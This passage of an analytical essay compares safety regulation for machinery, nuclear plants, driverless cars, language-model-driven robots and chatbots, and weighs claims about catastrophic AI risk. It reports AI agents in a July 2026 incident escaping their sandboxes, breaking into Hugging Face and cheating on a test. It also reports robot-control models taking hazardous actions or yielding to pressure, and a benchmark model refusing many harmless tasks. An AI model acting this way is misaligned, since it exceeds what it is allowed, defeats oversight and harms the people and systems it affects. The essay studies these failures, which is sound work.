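Manufacturers wanted the change because two laws would have covered the same component. A robot maker might have had to assess its risks, document its design and satisfy inspectors under the Machinery Regulation, then do much of it again under the AI Act. The technical standards explaining how to comply were also late. The Omnibus acknowledges both problems, citing possible overlaps and a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected.

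The ETUC replies that the AI Act already allowed companies to combine the paperwork. A recital in the Omnibus confirms this, listing three provisions that let companies fit AI risks into existing risk and quality systems. The law had therefore already partly solved the duplication that manufacturers complain about, though perhaps not in practice, because the guidelines on using those provisions are not due until August 2027.

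The ETUC imagines a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake instead. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC says the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act, which leaves workers in a two-year limbo.

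This is only partly right. The high-risk duties had not begun to apply to machinery, so the Omnibus did not take away any protection workers already had. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2027, and the one-year delay also affects other products, such as medical devices. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require records of safety-related decisions if the forklift's braking system is self-evolving. But authorities can request those records only to check that the machine complies with the law, and the provision does not give the driver or a safety representative a right to see them. The regulation also has no detailed rules on training data.

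The ETUC's argument about the future is stronger. If the machinery rules had stayed in the AI Act, they would have applied automatically in 2028. Now they depend on the Commission finishing its work, and Parliament or member state governments can block the result. The Omnibus has no provision to restore the AI Act's duties if the new rules come late. Until the new rules exist, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act and be presumed to comply, but as the ETUC points out, a standard can only explain how to meet a duty that the law imposes.

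The unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" will exclude systems like the forklift's brake. The new definition covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any component whose failure would endanger people. An automatic emergency brake fits both descriptions. Providers could still abuse the definition, because they state the intended purpose themselves and, under the Omnibus, systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience do not have a safety function. A manufacturer might call its system "braking assistance", but it would then have to explain why a failure would not endanger anyone.

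The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) also link high-risk status to whether the product needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and if the term turns out to exclude fixed models, a forklift maker with a fixed braking model may not need that assessment. The model would then fall outside the high-risk class, and the rules due in 2028 would not cover it. Whether those rules apply to the ETUC's forklift therefore depends more on the meaning of "self-evolving" than on the definition of a safety component.

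European law is becoming more favourable to accident victims. A revised directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that their updates cause. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove a defect, a court can presume one. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep good evidence even where no inspector demands it.

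### Layers of protection in nuclear plants

The Machinery Regulation exempts equipment for nuclear installations if compliance might undermine nuclear safety. Nuclear regulators have their own rules, based on the assumption that any single system may fail.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, describes five layers of defence for nuclear plants. Good design and operation should prevent faults. If a fault occurs, control systems should detect it and bring the plant back to normal. Safety systems then deal with accidents the designers anticipated. If the core begins to melt, further measures limit the damage, and emergency plans protect people outside the plant.

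Most reactors have a control system, which keeps power and temperature steady, and a protection system. American design criteria require enough separation between the two that a complete protection system still works if the control system fails. A learned component could in principle adjust the coolant flow without being able to prevent a shutdown. Its errors would still matter, because each one might trigger the protection system, which has more chances to fail the more often it has to act.

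Designers can use numerical goals for accident risk to work out how reliable these systems must be. The American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the IAEA's advisers have suggested 1 in 100,000 for new plants. If designers allow failed shutdowns to contribute 1 in a million per year to that risk, and the plant needs an emergency shutdown about once a year, the protection system can fail only about once in a million demands.

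Several nuclear regulators have agreed on a common position that advises extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. To reach one failure in a million demands, designers would need a backup that fails no more than once in 100, and convincing evidence that the same cause will not defeat both systems. At Sizewell B in England, the main protection system uses computers, while a secondary system uses older magnetic logic with no software.

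Under the IAEA's design requirements, if engineers can't demonstrate with high confidence that computer-based equipment is reliable, they must provide a different means of performing any essential safety function it serves. The requirements don't ban neural networks, but an operator using one for protection would also have to install a conventional system that could do the job, and would then find it hard to show what the network added.

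### What AI does in nuclear plants

Nuclear plant operators have made public mostly advisory uses of AI. Programs check pumps and turbines for signs of wear, help inspectors read ultrasonic scans of metal, and sort the thousands of problem reports that staff write each year. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff use a generative AI tool to search technical documents. No commercial power reactor is publicly known to rely on a learned component for a safety function such as shutting down the reactor or cooling the core.

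Advice can still affect safety. If a program that sorts problem reports marks a leaking valve as trivial, the repair may wait for months. No single reading would look alarming, and the protection system would not act until the valve failed. The plant's other layers of protection should then handle the failure, but one layer would have been weaker than the operators believed.

In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging each use by how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A tool that suggests search results to an engineer needs much less scrutiny than one that moves control rods. The regulators consider existing nuclear standards a good starting point but acknowledge that they were not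 written for AI. They also advise designing the surrounding system so that the plant stays safe if the AI fails.

The paper is advice and creates no new duties, but it is the clearest official statement of the principle that the strictness of safety requirements should depend on how serious a failure would be. It also treats autonomy as a separate question, which is easy to miss when simply contrasting chatbots with machines.

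European operators may also have duties under the AI Act. According to the Mondaq commentary, the Act separately classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating. Because nuclear power stations supply electricity, these rules might cover machine-learning safety components in them from December 2027. In practice, the nuclear regulator's demands would almost certainly be stricter.

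### Using AI to speed up licensing

AI has a more immediate role in reactor licensing. An application for a new design can run to thousands of pages, with far more pages of supporting calculations and test records. In May 2025 the president ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Two months later, Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced a project to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that applicants submit. Supporters say that the software frees engineers from routine writing by assembling material from existing documents, and that people check the result.

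Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue against this idea in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report that the AI Now Institute published in November 2025. They argue that during licensing, engineers discover hazards and regulators test their reasoning, and that the documents only record this work. A program can produce a fluent safety report without anyone having done that work. They also object that the AI industry's demand for electricity has become a justification for weakening nuclear safety limits, and they worry about giving AI companies sensitive nuclear data.

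Their main argument is persuasive for safety analysis, but less so for clerical work. If a tool formats references or finds every page that mentions a valve, an engineer can check the output quickly and loses few insights. If it explains why two backups will not fail together, the reviewing engineer may accept a plausible paragraph without looking for a pipe or power cable that the backups share. How useful human checking is depends on whether the reviewer would have found the problem independently, and a tight deadline makes that less likely.

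The risk grows if regulators use similar tools to review applications. An applicant's model might miss a hazard because documents about earlier reactors rarely mention it, and the regulator's model might miss it for the same reason. Two reviews would then offer little more protection than one. Research that Tan cites indicates that language models make correlated errors. Neither model would control the reactor, but an error in the safety analysis could leave a flaw in the plant for its entire life.

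### Who must prove what

The sectors differ most in whether someone outside the company has to be convinced before the public is exposed.

| Product | Who has to be convinced | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car under UN, EU or British rules | An approval authority | No unreasonable risk, generally judged against a careful human driver | Before use, with monitoring afterwards |
| Driverless car under US federal rules | Nobody, as the manufacturer certifies itself | That the equipment meets federal standards | The regulator usually acts after a defect appears |
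| EU machine with a self-evolving safety function | An outside assessor | That it meets the safety requirements, with no set failure rate | Before sale, from January 2027 |
| Nuclear reactor | The nuclear regulator | Several independent layers that together meet strict goals | Before construction and operation, and throughout its life |

Much of the world therefore holds machines to a higher standard, but American federal law does not require driverless cars to meet it in advance. The standard also does not rise consistently with the potential harm. A driverless car could kill as many people in Phoenix as in Paris, but only in Paris would its driving software need a public authority's approval.

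Where safety standards for AI do exist, they mostly require a convincing argument that the system is safe and continued checks of that argument, because testing can show so little. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the judgment of whoever reviews the argument, so an approval authority needs staff who understand machine learning well enough to see what a manufacturer has left out.

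Engineers can keep learned components out of a nuclear reactor's protection system because its task is narrow and conventional electronics already perform it well. The same is often true of an industrial robot, which can stop when a scanner detects something nearby. But in a driverless car, almost every steering and braking decision affects safety, and no conventional system can make them all. Regulators of driverless cars therefore have to judge the learned component itself, using methods that nuclear regulators have so far not had to rely on.

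## Does the line between chatbots and machines still hold?

Shladover and Cummings argue for two standards of proof because they have two kinds of product in mind. But developers now use language models to control robots, so a regulator judging a machine's learned component may find the same kind of model that runs a chatbot. Families have also gone to court over deaths they blame on chatbots, which control no machinery.

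### From words to motor commands

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model has had further training so that it can also produce movements. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, describe an early one from Google DeepMind. If someone tells a robot like this to pick up a sponge, it works roughly as follows:

1. Speech recognition turns the spoken instruction into text, and the software puts the text into a question about what the robot should do next.
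2. The model receives the question together with the current camera image.
3. It predicts the next piece of its answer, as a chatbot does, but it can choose only from 256 symbols that stand for movements.
4. The answer is a short string of numbers. They specify how far to move the hand in three directions, how far to turn it around three axes, how wide to open the gripper, and whether the task is finished.
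5. Ordinary software converts the numbers into motor commands. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle starts again.

If the 256 symbols for sideways movement run from 10 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. Symbol 128 then means hardly any movement, and symbol 241 means almost 9 centimetres to the right.

RT-2 learned from web pictures and text as well as from recordings of robots in an office kitchen. The web material let it do things the recordings did not cover, such as choosing a rock as an improvised hammer. But the largest version made only one to three decisions a second. A child's hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel between 33 centimetres and a metre between decisions, so a faster system has to prevent collisions.

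Until recently, general-purpose models were nearly useless at moving a robot arm directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of simulated arms without training it on robot data for the test. It completed 22.48% of 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, while the best of 40 purpose-built robot models completed 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.88%.

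The comparison slightly favours Astra, because it received written task descriptions and the robot models did not. Astra was good at tasks that depend on understanding, such as arranging number blocks, but it never inserted tubes into a rack. In one attempt it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. It is far too unreliable for a hospital ward. Still, a customer can now connect a model sold for office work to a robot arm and get some useful work from it, regardless of what its developer intended.

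### Neither a chatbot with a motor nor a doomsday machine

Some robot safety researchers argued in 2026 that physical AI poses different risks from both chatbots and the AI in doomsday scenarios. A typical failure would injure one person or wreck one vehicle rather than cause human extinction, but the methods that make chatbots safer do not transfer well to machines.

Their argument starts from the difference between avoiding collisions and choosing the right act. A laser scanner can stop a robot arm before it hits someone, but it cannot tell that a soft toy should not go on a hot stove. Sometimes even a perfect record of the movement would not show whether the act was right. Chest compressions that break a rib may save a patient whose heart has stopped, but using the same force on a healthy person is an assault.

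These researchers are too generous in regarding collision avoidance as largely solved. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for robot safety, point out that most jobs involving contact still require fences or similar equipment. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed has to press against the patient, so a guard that enforces a minimum distance doesn't help.

Software developers can also try out an action in a sealed environment, rehearse it on an exact copy of the real data and undo it afterwards. These safeguards are less reliable for robots. A simulator only approximates how a wet glass slips, a log records what the sensors reported, which may differ from what happened, and nobody can undo an acid spill. Software has some of the same limits, because AI agents have broken out of sealed environments and nobody can recall a leaked file. Stopping a robot safely can also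 be difficult, since a drone falls if its motors stop.

Many machines may also share one model. Waymo's recalls affected one company's cars, but several robot makers could build on the same base model and inherit the same flaw. A hospital that bought two brands so that one would still work if the other failed might then have much less protection than it thought.

Alt and colleagues are less willing to dismiss fears of AI catastrophe. They expect advanced robots to bring physical versions of the existential risks discussed for language models, for instance if robots could build more robots. Current machines are much too clumsy for that, although Astra's success rate was about 25 times that of GPT-5.5.

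### Testing whether models recognise danger

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models understand physical dangers of this less obvious kind. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues made a second version from injury reports from American hospitals and limits on what robots can do. They used AI to turn these into written scenes, images and short videos, and people supplied or checked the answers.

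| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenes | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | The same scenes | 74% for the best model |
| Point only to objects the robot may handle | 164 images, each with a stated limit | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |
| Identify the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 videos | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

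The models did best when given a written description of the scene. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and a robot has to work from video. But these were the models available in September 2025, and training one of Google's robot models on just 200 examples gave it a lower violation rate than any of its rivals.

Newer benchmarks test whether models can plan safely as well as recognise unsafe actions. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models recognised more than 90% of unsafe actions. When the models had to plan a whole household task safely, the best succeeded 78.19% of the time and the others less than 65%. Some drop is expected, because a model that handles each hazard correctly 90% of the time will get through a task with five separate hazards only 59% of the time.

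*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets 1,632 tasks in which a model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. In the tasks that unfold over time, it can also recover from a mistake or call a person. An answer counts as fully correct only if the response, the explanation of the hazard and the proposed action are all right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it was needlessly cautious in 49.2% of the single-image tasks it could simply have carried out.

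The tests contain far more hazards than an ordinary working day, so these scores are not failure rates in service. The tests also have too few tasks to establish a very low error rate. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on all 1,632 tasks would support an error rate of at most about 0.18%. That is low enough for SIL 2 but not SIL 3, and only if the tasks resembled the robot's actual work.

A robot can also pass a safety test through clumsiness rather than good judgement. A robot that never pours bleach into acid may be unable to grip the bottle. *HazardArena* (2026) therefore pairs each dangerous scene with a safe one that requires the same movements, so researchers can tell whether the robot could have done the dangerous thing.

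The opposite problem affects *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), which showed hazardous scenes and instructions to thirteen models that predict robot movements. Under its strictest criterion, ten model families gave an unsafe response every time. But any predicted movement above a small threshold counted as unsafe, and no robot moved. Models that learn by copying demonstrations may rarely see an example of doing nothing, so the result probably reflects their training more than how often they would hurt someone.

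### The same model in chat and in control

None of these tests shows whether a model that gives safe advice will also act safely. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examined this by giving six models the same eleven laboratory and household tasks in several forms, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. Each instruction sounds harmless, but something in the scene makes it dangerous to follow. In one task, the robot is told to clear a knife off a board, and the only free space is a child's toy box.

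| Model | Dangerous action in chat | Dangerous action when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The three models named in the table are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other three, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. A model therefore does not have to become less safe when it controls a robot, and the difference between the two groups may come from how broadly the developers trained their models to act safely.

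In 73% of the runs that ended badly, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. One task involves mixing the contents of two bottles, which turn out to be bleach and hydrochloric acid. DeepSeek's model worked out that this would release chlorine gas, but it poured anyway and planned to mention the gas in its report.

Human supervision sometimes led models to take dangerous actions they had at first refused. When a model refused, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard. About 41% of dangerous actions came after such pressure, mostly after the first reassurance. OpenAI's models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the arm.

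The study has one author, who also co-wrote the case for robot safety research above. Its eleven simulated tasks are too few to rank the models reliably, but the gap for DeepSeek's model is wide enough to show that a good safety record in chat cannot replace a test on the machine. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have also induced real robots that run on language models to act harmfully.

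### What the cyber agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published guidance that covers language models in industrial plants. Other American agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them. The guidance applies to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes in places like power stations and water works.

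CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. It concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

This still allows some learned components. The agencies note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or keep a process in a known safe state. They say language models typically work in a company's business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

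CISA defines safety here as functional safety, the kind that emergency stops provide. A factory could follow the advice by keeping language models out of its emergency stop and still let one choose which bottle a robot pours. Pouring is not a safety function, so the factory might not class the choice as a safety decision, yet in Alt's bleach task that choice creates the hazard. The guidance is also voluntary.

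### Grave harm without a motor

A chatbot needs a person to act on its words. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), from PAISI, a new institute that promotes research on robot safety, calls this a bottleneck that robots would remove. It cites a pending lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. He waited for a truck that did not arrive, then went home.

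The bottleneck offers no protection when the person at risk is the user. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

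These claims remain allegations. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. The judge had earlier allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. At least for those claims, she treated the chatbot as a product that can be defective, like a saw or a car.

If the allegations are true, most of the argument for strict standards also applies to chatbots. A death that follows a conversation with a chatbot is as severe and irreversible as one that follows a crash. A reader normally has time to check a chatbot's answer, but someone in a suicidal crisis won't check it as well as the careful reader who catches 99 of every 100 mistakes.

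OpenAI figures from October 2025 indicate how many people might be exposed. The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 1.2 million people a week.

ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their distress. In a federal survey for 2023, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, and many people presumably already have such thoughts when they turn to a chatbot. Some may get useful help. Safety depends on how often the chatbot makes things worse. If it gave a seriously harmful reply to one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million people, 1,500 would receive one every week. Even at one in a million, there would be about 78 such replies a year.

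OpenAI reported that its updated model responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The remaining 9% is far higher than one in a million, but the company had chosen difficult conversations, so it is not the failure rate in everyday use.

An average over all users can make such harm look negligible. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users caused ten deaths a week, or 520 a year. The average user's risk would be about 1 in 1.9 million per year, a level British regulators consider broadly acceptable. But if all the deaths were among 1.5 million vulnerable people, their risk would be about 1 in 2,900, well above the usual maximum of 1 in 10,000 for the public. If different people were in crisis each week, so that the vulnerable group totalled 15 million over the year, the risk would be about 1 in 29,000, which is tolerable under the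 British scheme only if the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

### Where the bar should attach

Alt's results suggest that a model can be fairly safe in one setting and dangerous in another, which is a reason not to set the standard for the model alone. A standard strict enough for a care robot would also be excessive for a model that only drafts invitations. The advantage of a model-only standard is that a regulator could assess each model once.

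Khlaaf's proposal to set it for the declared use suits a crane or a haul truck better than a chatbot. A teenager may start confiding in a homework helper, a use nobody declared. OpenAI's figures show that such conversations are common, so they are foreseeable regardless of the terms of service.

The safety requirement should therefore apply to the whole system as people use it, much as the safety function for a rotating blade includes everything from the switch to the brake. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes such a design for robots, in which the model reasons about whether an act is sensible and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions. If the robot sorts plastic bottles behind a fence, the fence and an independent stop provide most of the protection, and the model's judgement hardly matters. If it hands out medicine in a care home, no scanner will detect that it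 has picked the wrong pills for a patient with an allergy. A check against the prescription would catch some of these mistakes, but preventing the rest depends on the model's judgement.

A chatbot that people confide in resembles the care robot more than the fenced robot does. Its safeguards might include age checks, crisis-detection software and people who can take over. That software has to interpret language, so it cannot be as simple as a guard that compares a distance with a limit. For both the chatbot and the care robot, the developer has to provide evidence about the learned component's judgement, and whether the system has a motor makes little difference to how hard that is.

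Judging whole systems still leaves work for the model's developer. Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory testing and certification of robots that use AI, but a robot's certificate would mean little if the model inside it changed a month later without further tests. Robot makers also cannot see the risk across all the products that share a model. Five makers could each show that their own 2,000 machines were acceptably safe, but one flaw in the shared model could make all 10,000 fail on the same day. The model's developer is much better placed to look for such a flaw and warn all five companies if it finds one.

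## Is catastrophic AI risk speculative, and does it distract from physical safety?

Critics describe the danger that AI will escape human control and kill everyone as science fiction, but they don't say that about the danger that a flaw in one shared model could make thousands of robots fail on the same day. They tend to complain that the first danger is speculative and that talking about it distracts people from harm AI already does. Either complaint could be true without the other, because a real danger can still take up too much of a regulator's time, and talk of an imaginary one may not distract anyone.

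### Three tests of a hazard

Calling a risk "speculative" can mean that no one can describe, step by step, how it could occur, that no milder version has happened yet, or that no one can estimate how often the harm will happen.

For a driverless car that fails to see a pedestrian, the answer to each question is yes. The camera records a person, the model does not recognise the shape, and the car does not brake. Waymo's cars had about 7 pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one in roughly 39 million miles. With so few crashes, the true figure could be between about 19 million and 96 million miles per crash, and some of the crashes probably had causes other than a failure to see the pedestrian. But the rate can be estimated, and more driving will improve the estimate.

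A flaw that makes a whole fleet crash at once is harder to assess. How it would happen is fairly clear, since every car runs the same software. Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones each involved a defect shared by every recalled car. But no such defect has yet caused a mass crash, and by the 3/n rule, six years of public rides rule out only mass crashes that happen more than once every two years. Regulators can therefore take a hazard seriously without knowing its frequency, provided they understand how it would happen and have seen its early stages.

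### The agent incidents of 2026

Until recently, the case for worrying about loss of control rested mostly on argument. That changed in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, without any person telling them to, escaped the computers meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

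Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied the agents' behavior. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

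Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. The agents had begun leaving each other messages on 12 May, and they gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. Because both events fall outside the dates the groups were asked to examine, the public depends on OpenAI and the advisers who worked with it for information about them.

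The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found them, so they kept going, although the attack did not improve their scores.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and concludes that the AI did not know it was hacking. OpenAI's later account contradicts this for at least one agent, which described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning. The attack continued anyway. In a hazard analysis, behaviour matters more than motive, as it does when a robot arm restarts with someone inside its enclosure.

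OpenAI also missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of that earlier finding. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. By its own timeline, the agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day it finished the repair.

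Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in cases going back to April. METR has counted 44 cases in which a leading company's agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or made up results. METR asks companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Airlines and railways have handled incidents this way for decades.

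These cases are strong evidence that AI agents can take unauthorised action in real systems, but no evidence that they can damage machinery, because Hugging Face's servers don't control valves or turbines. They should still worry any plant operator who assumes that a computer cut off from the internet will stay cut off.

### How far July was from catastrophe

A catastrophe would require several more steps than the agents took.

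| Step | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents act without authorisation in real systems | They did |
| Their operator fails to notice | OpenAI took about nine days to connect the attack with its own agents |
| They get round attempts to contain them | They escaped again after a repair, though OpenAI did not yet understand what it had to contain |
| Nobody can stop them | OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible |
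| They do irreversible harm on a vast scale | They did not |

Gardels says in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that the July attack has made a theoretical worry real. He quotes Stuart Russell, who describes a "loss-of-control transition" after which an AI system achieves its objectives regardless of what people want. The attack did not meet that description, because OpenAI shut the agents down and they did not even raise their scores.

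Russell also describes an earlier transition that is harder to see, when the time left before such a system exists becomes shorter than the time researchers need to learn how to control it. Most of the people he talks to think this has already happened. They may be right, but their view depends on forecasts of both times, and no incident report could confirm it.

No one can calculate a rate from the incidents either. METR's 44 cases would be alarming if they came from a million runs, but much less so if they came from a hundred billion. The 1,200 agents in July influenced one another, so they do not count as 1,200 separate failures. OpenAI also ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have, so even an exact rate for these tests would not apply to the products.

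The record so far is almost useless for estimating the risk of extinction. Nearly four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, which by the same statistical reasoning rules out only a yearly chance above roughly one in two. Even this overstates the evidence, since nobody would be left to record an extinction.

Estimates of catastrophic risk rest on judgement. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Because Christiano's forecast is conditional, it could be correct even if extinction is unlikely. Developers might improve alignment first or never build superintelligence. Russell's comparison with nuclear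 limits requires an unconditional figure, and nobody has a sound method for producing one.

| Hazard | Can anyone describe the steps? | Have milder versions happened? | Can anyone estimate a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car fails to see a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths |
| One flaw makes a whole fleet crash | Yes | Yes | Only a loose upper limit |
| AI agents break into real systems unasked | Yes | Yes, and so has the hazard itself | Not from published data |
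| AI causes human extinction | The early steps only | The early steps only | No |

It is therefore fair to call extinction from AI speculative, but no longer fair to say the same of loss of control in general. Both begin with the same steps, but it would take further evidence to show that loss of control is likely to lead to extinction.

### What sceptics can still argue

In 2023 the editors of Nature called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to them, also discusses a Washington Post article that called the danger "purely hypothetical". At the time, that reasonably described everything in the table above from rogue agents onwards.

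The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender complained in Scientific American the same year that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or groups funded heavily by industry, and that outsiders often cannot reproduce it. Their complaint has held up better. OpenAI's choice of dates for the July review illustrates this problem. But it is hard to dismiss the whole incident as marketing, because Hugging Face was the victim and reported the break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible.

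The most developed sceptical case is probably *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes.

Both sides could cite the July incident in support of their views. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that ordinary controls were missing, since the agents ran under reduced safeguards and a warning from May never reached the right managers. Their opponents could say that a leading AI company with a security team failed at the very measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. OpenAI says many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable. If 100 organisations each ran such agents and each had a 99% chance of containing them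 for a year, about one a year would fail. Whether ordinary controls are enough therefore depends on how bad a single failure can be, and the two sides disagree most about that.

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations, took a position between them in February 2026. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The attack on Hugging Face five months later confirmed the improvement. It did not refute the judgement about loss of control, which concerned systems that nobody could bring back under control.

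### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

The complaint about distraction is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants outside the control group read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. If the complaint is right, people who had read about existential risk should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

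The table shows how far their ratings differed from the control group's. Study 3 repeated measures from the earlier studies.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
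| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm.

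The only result that supports the critics is the 0.42-point drop in the rated impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It was not reproduced in Study 3. The published figures for that study imply an effect between a drop of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. A real effect in Britain remains possible, because half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were.

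People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

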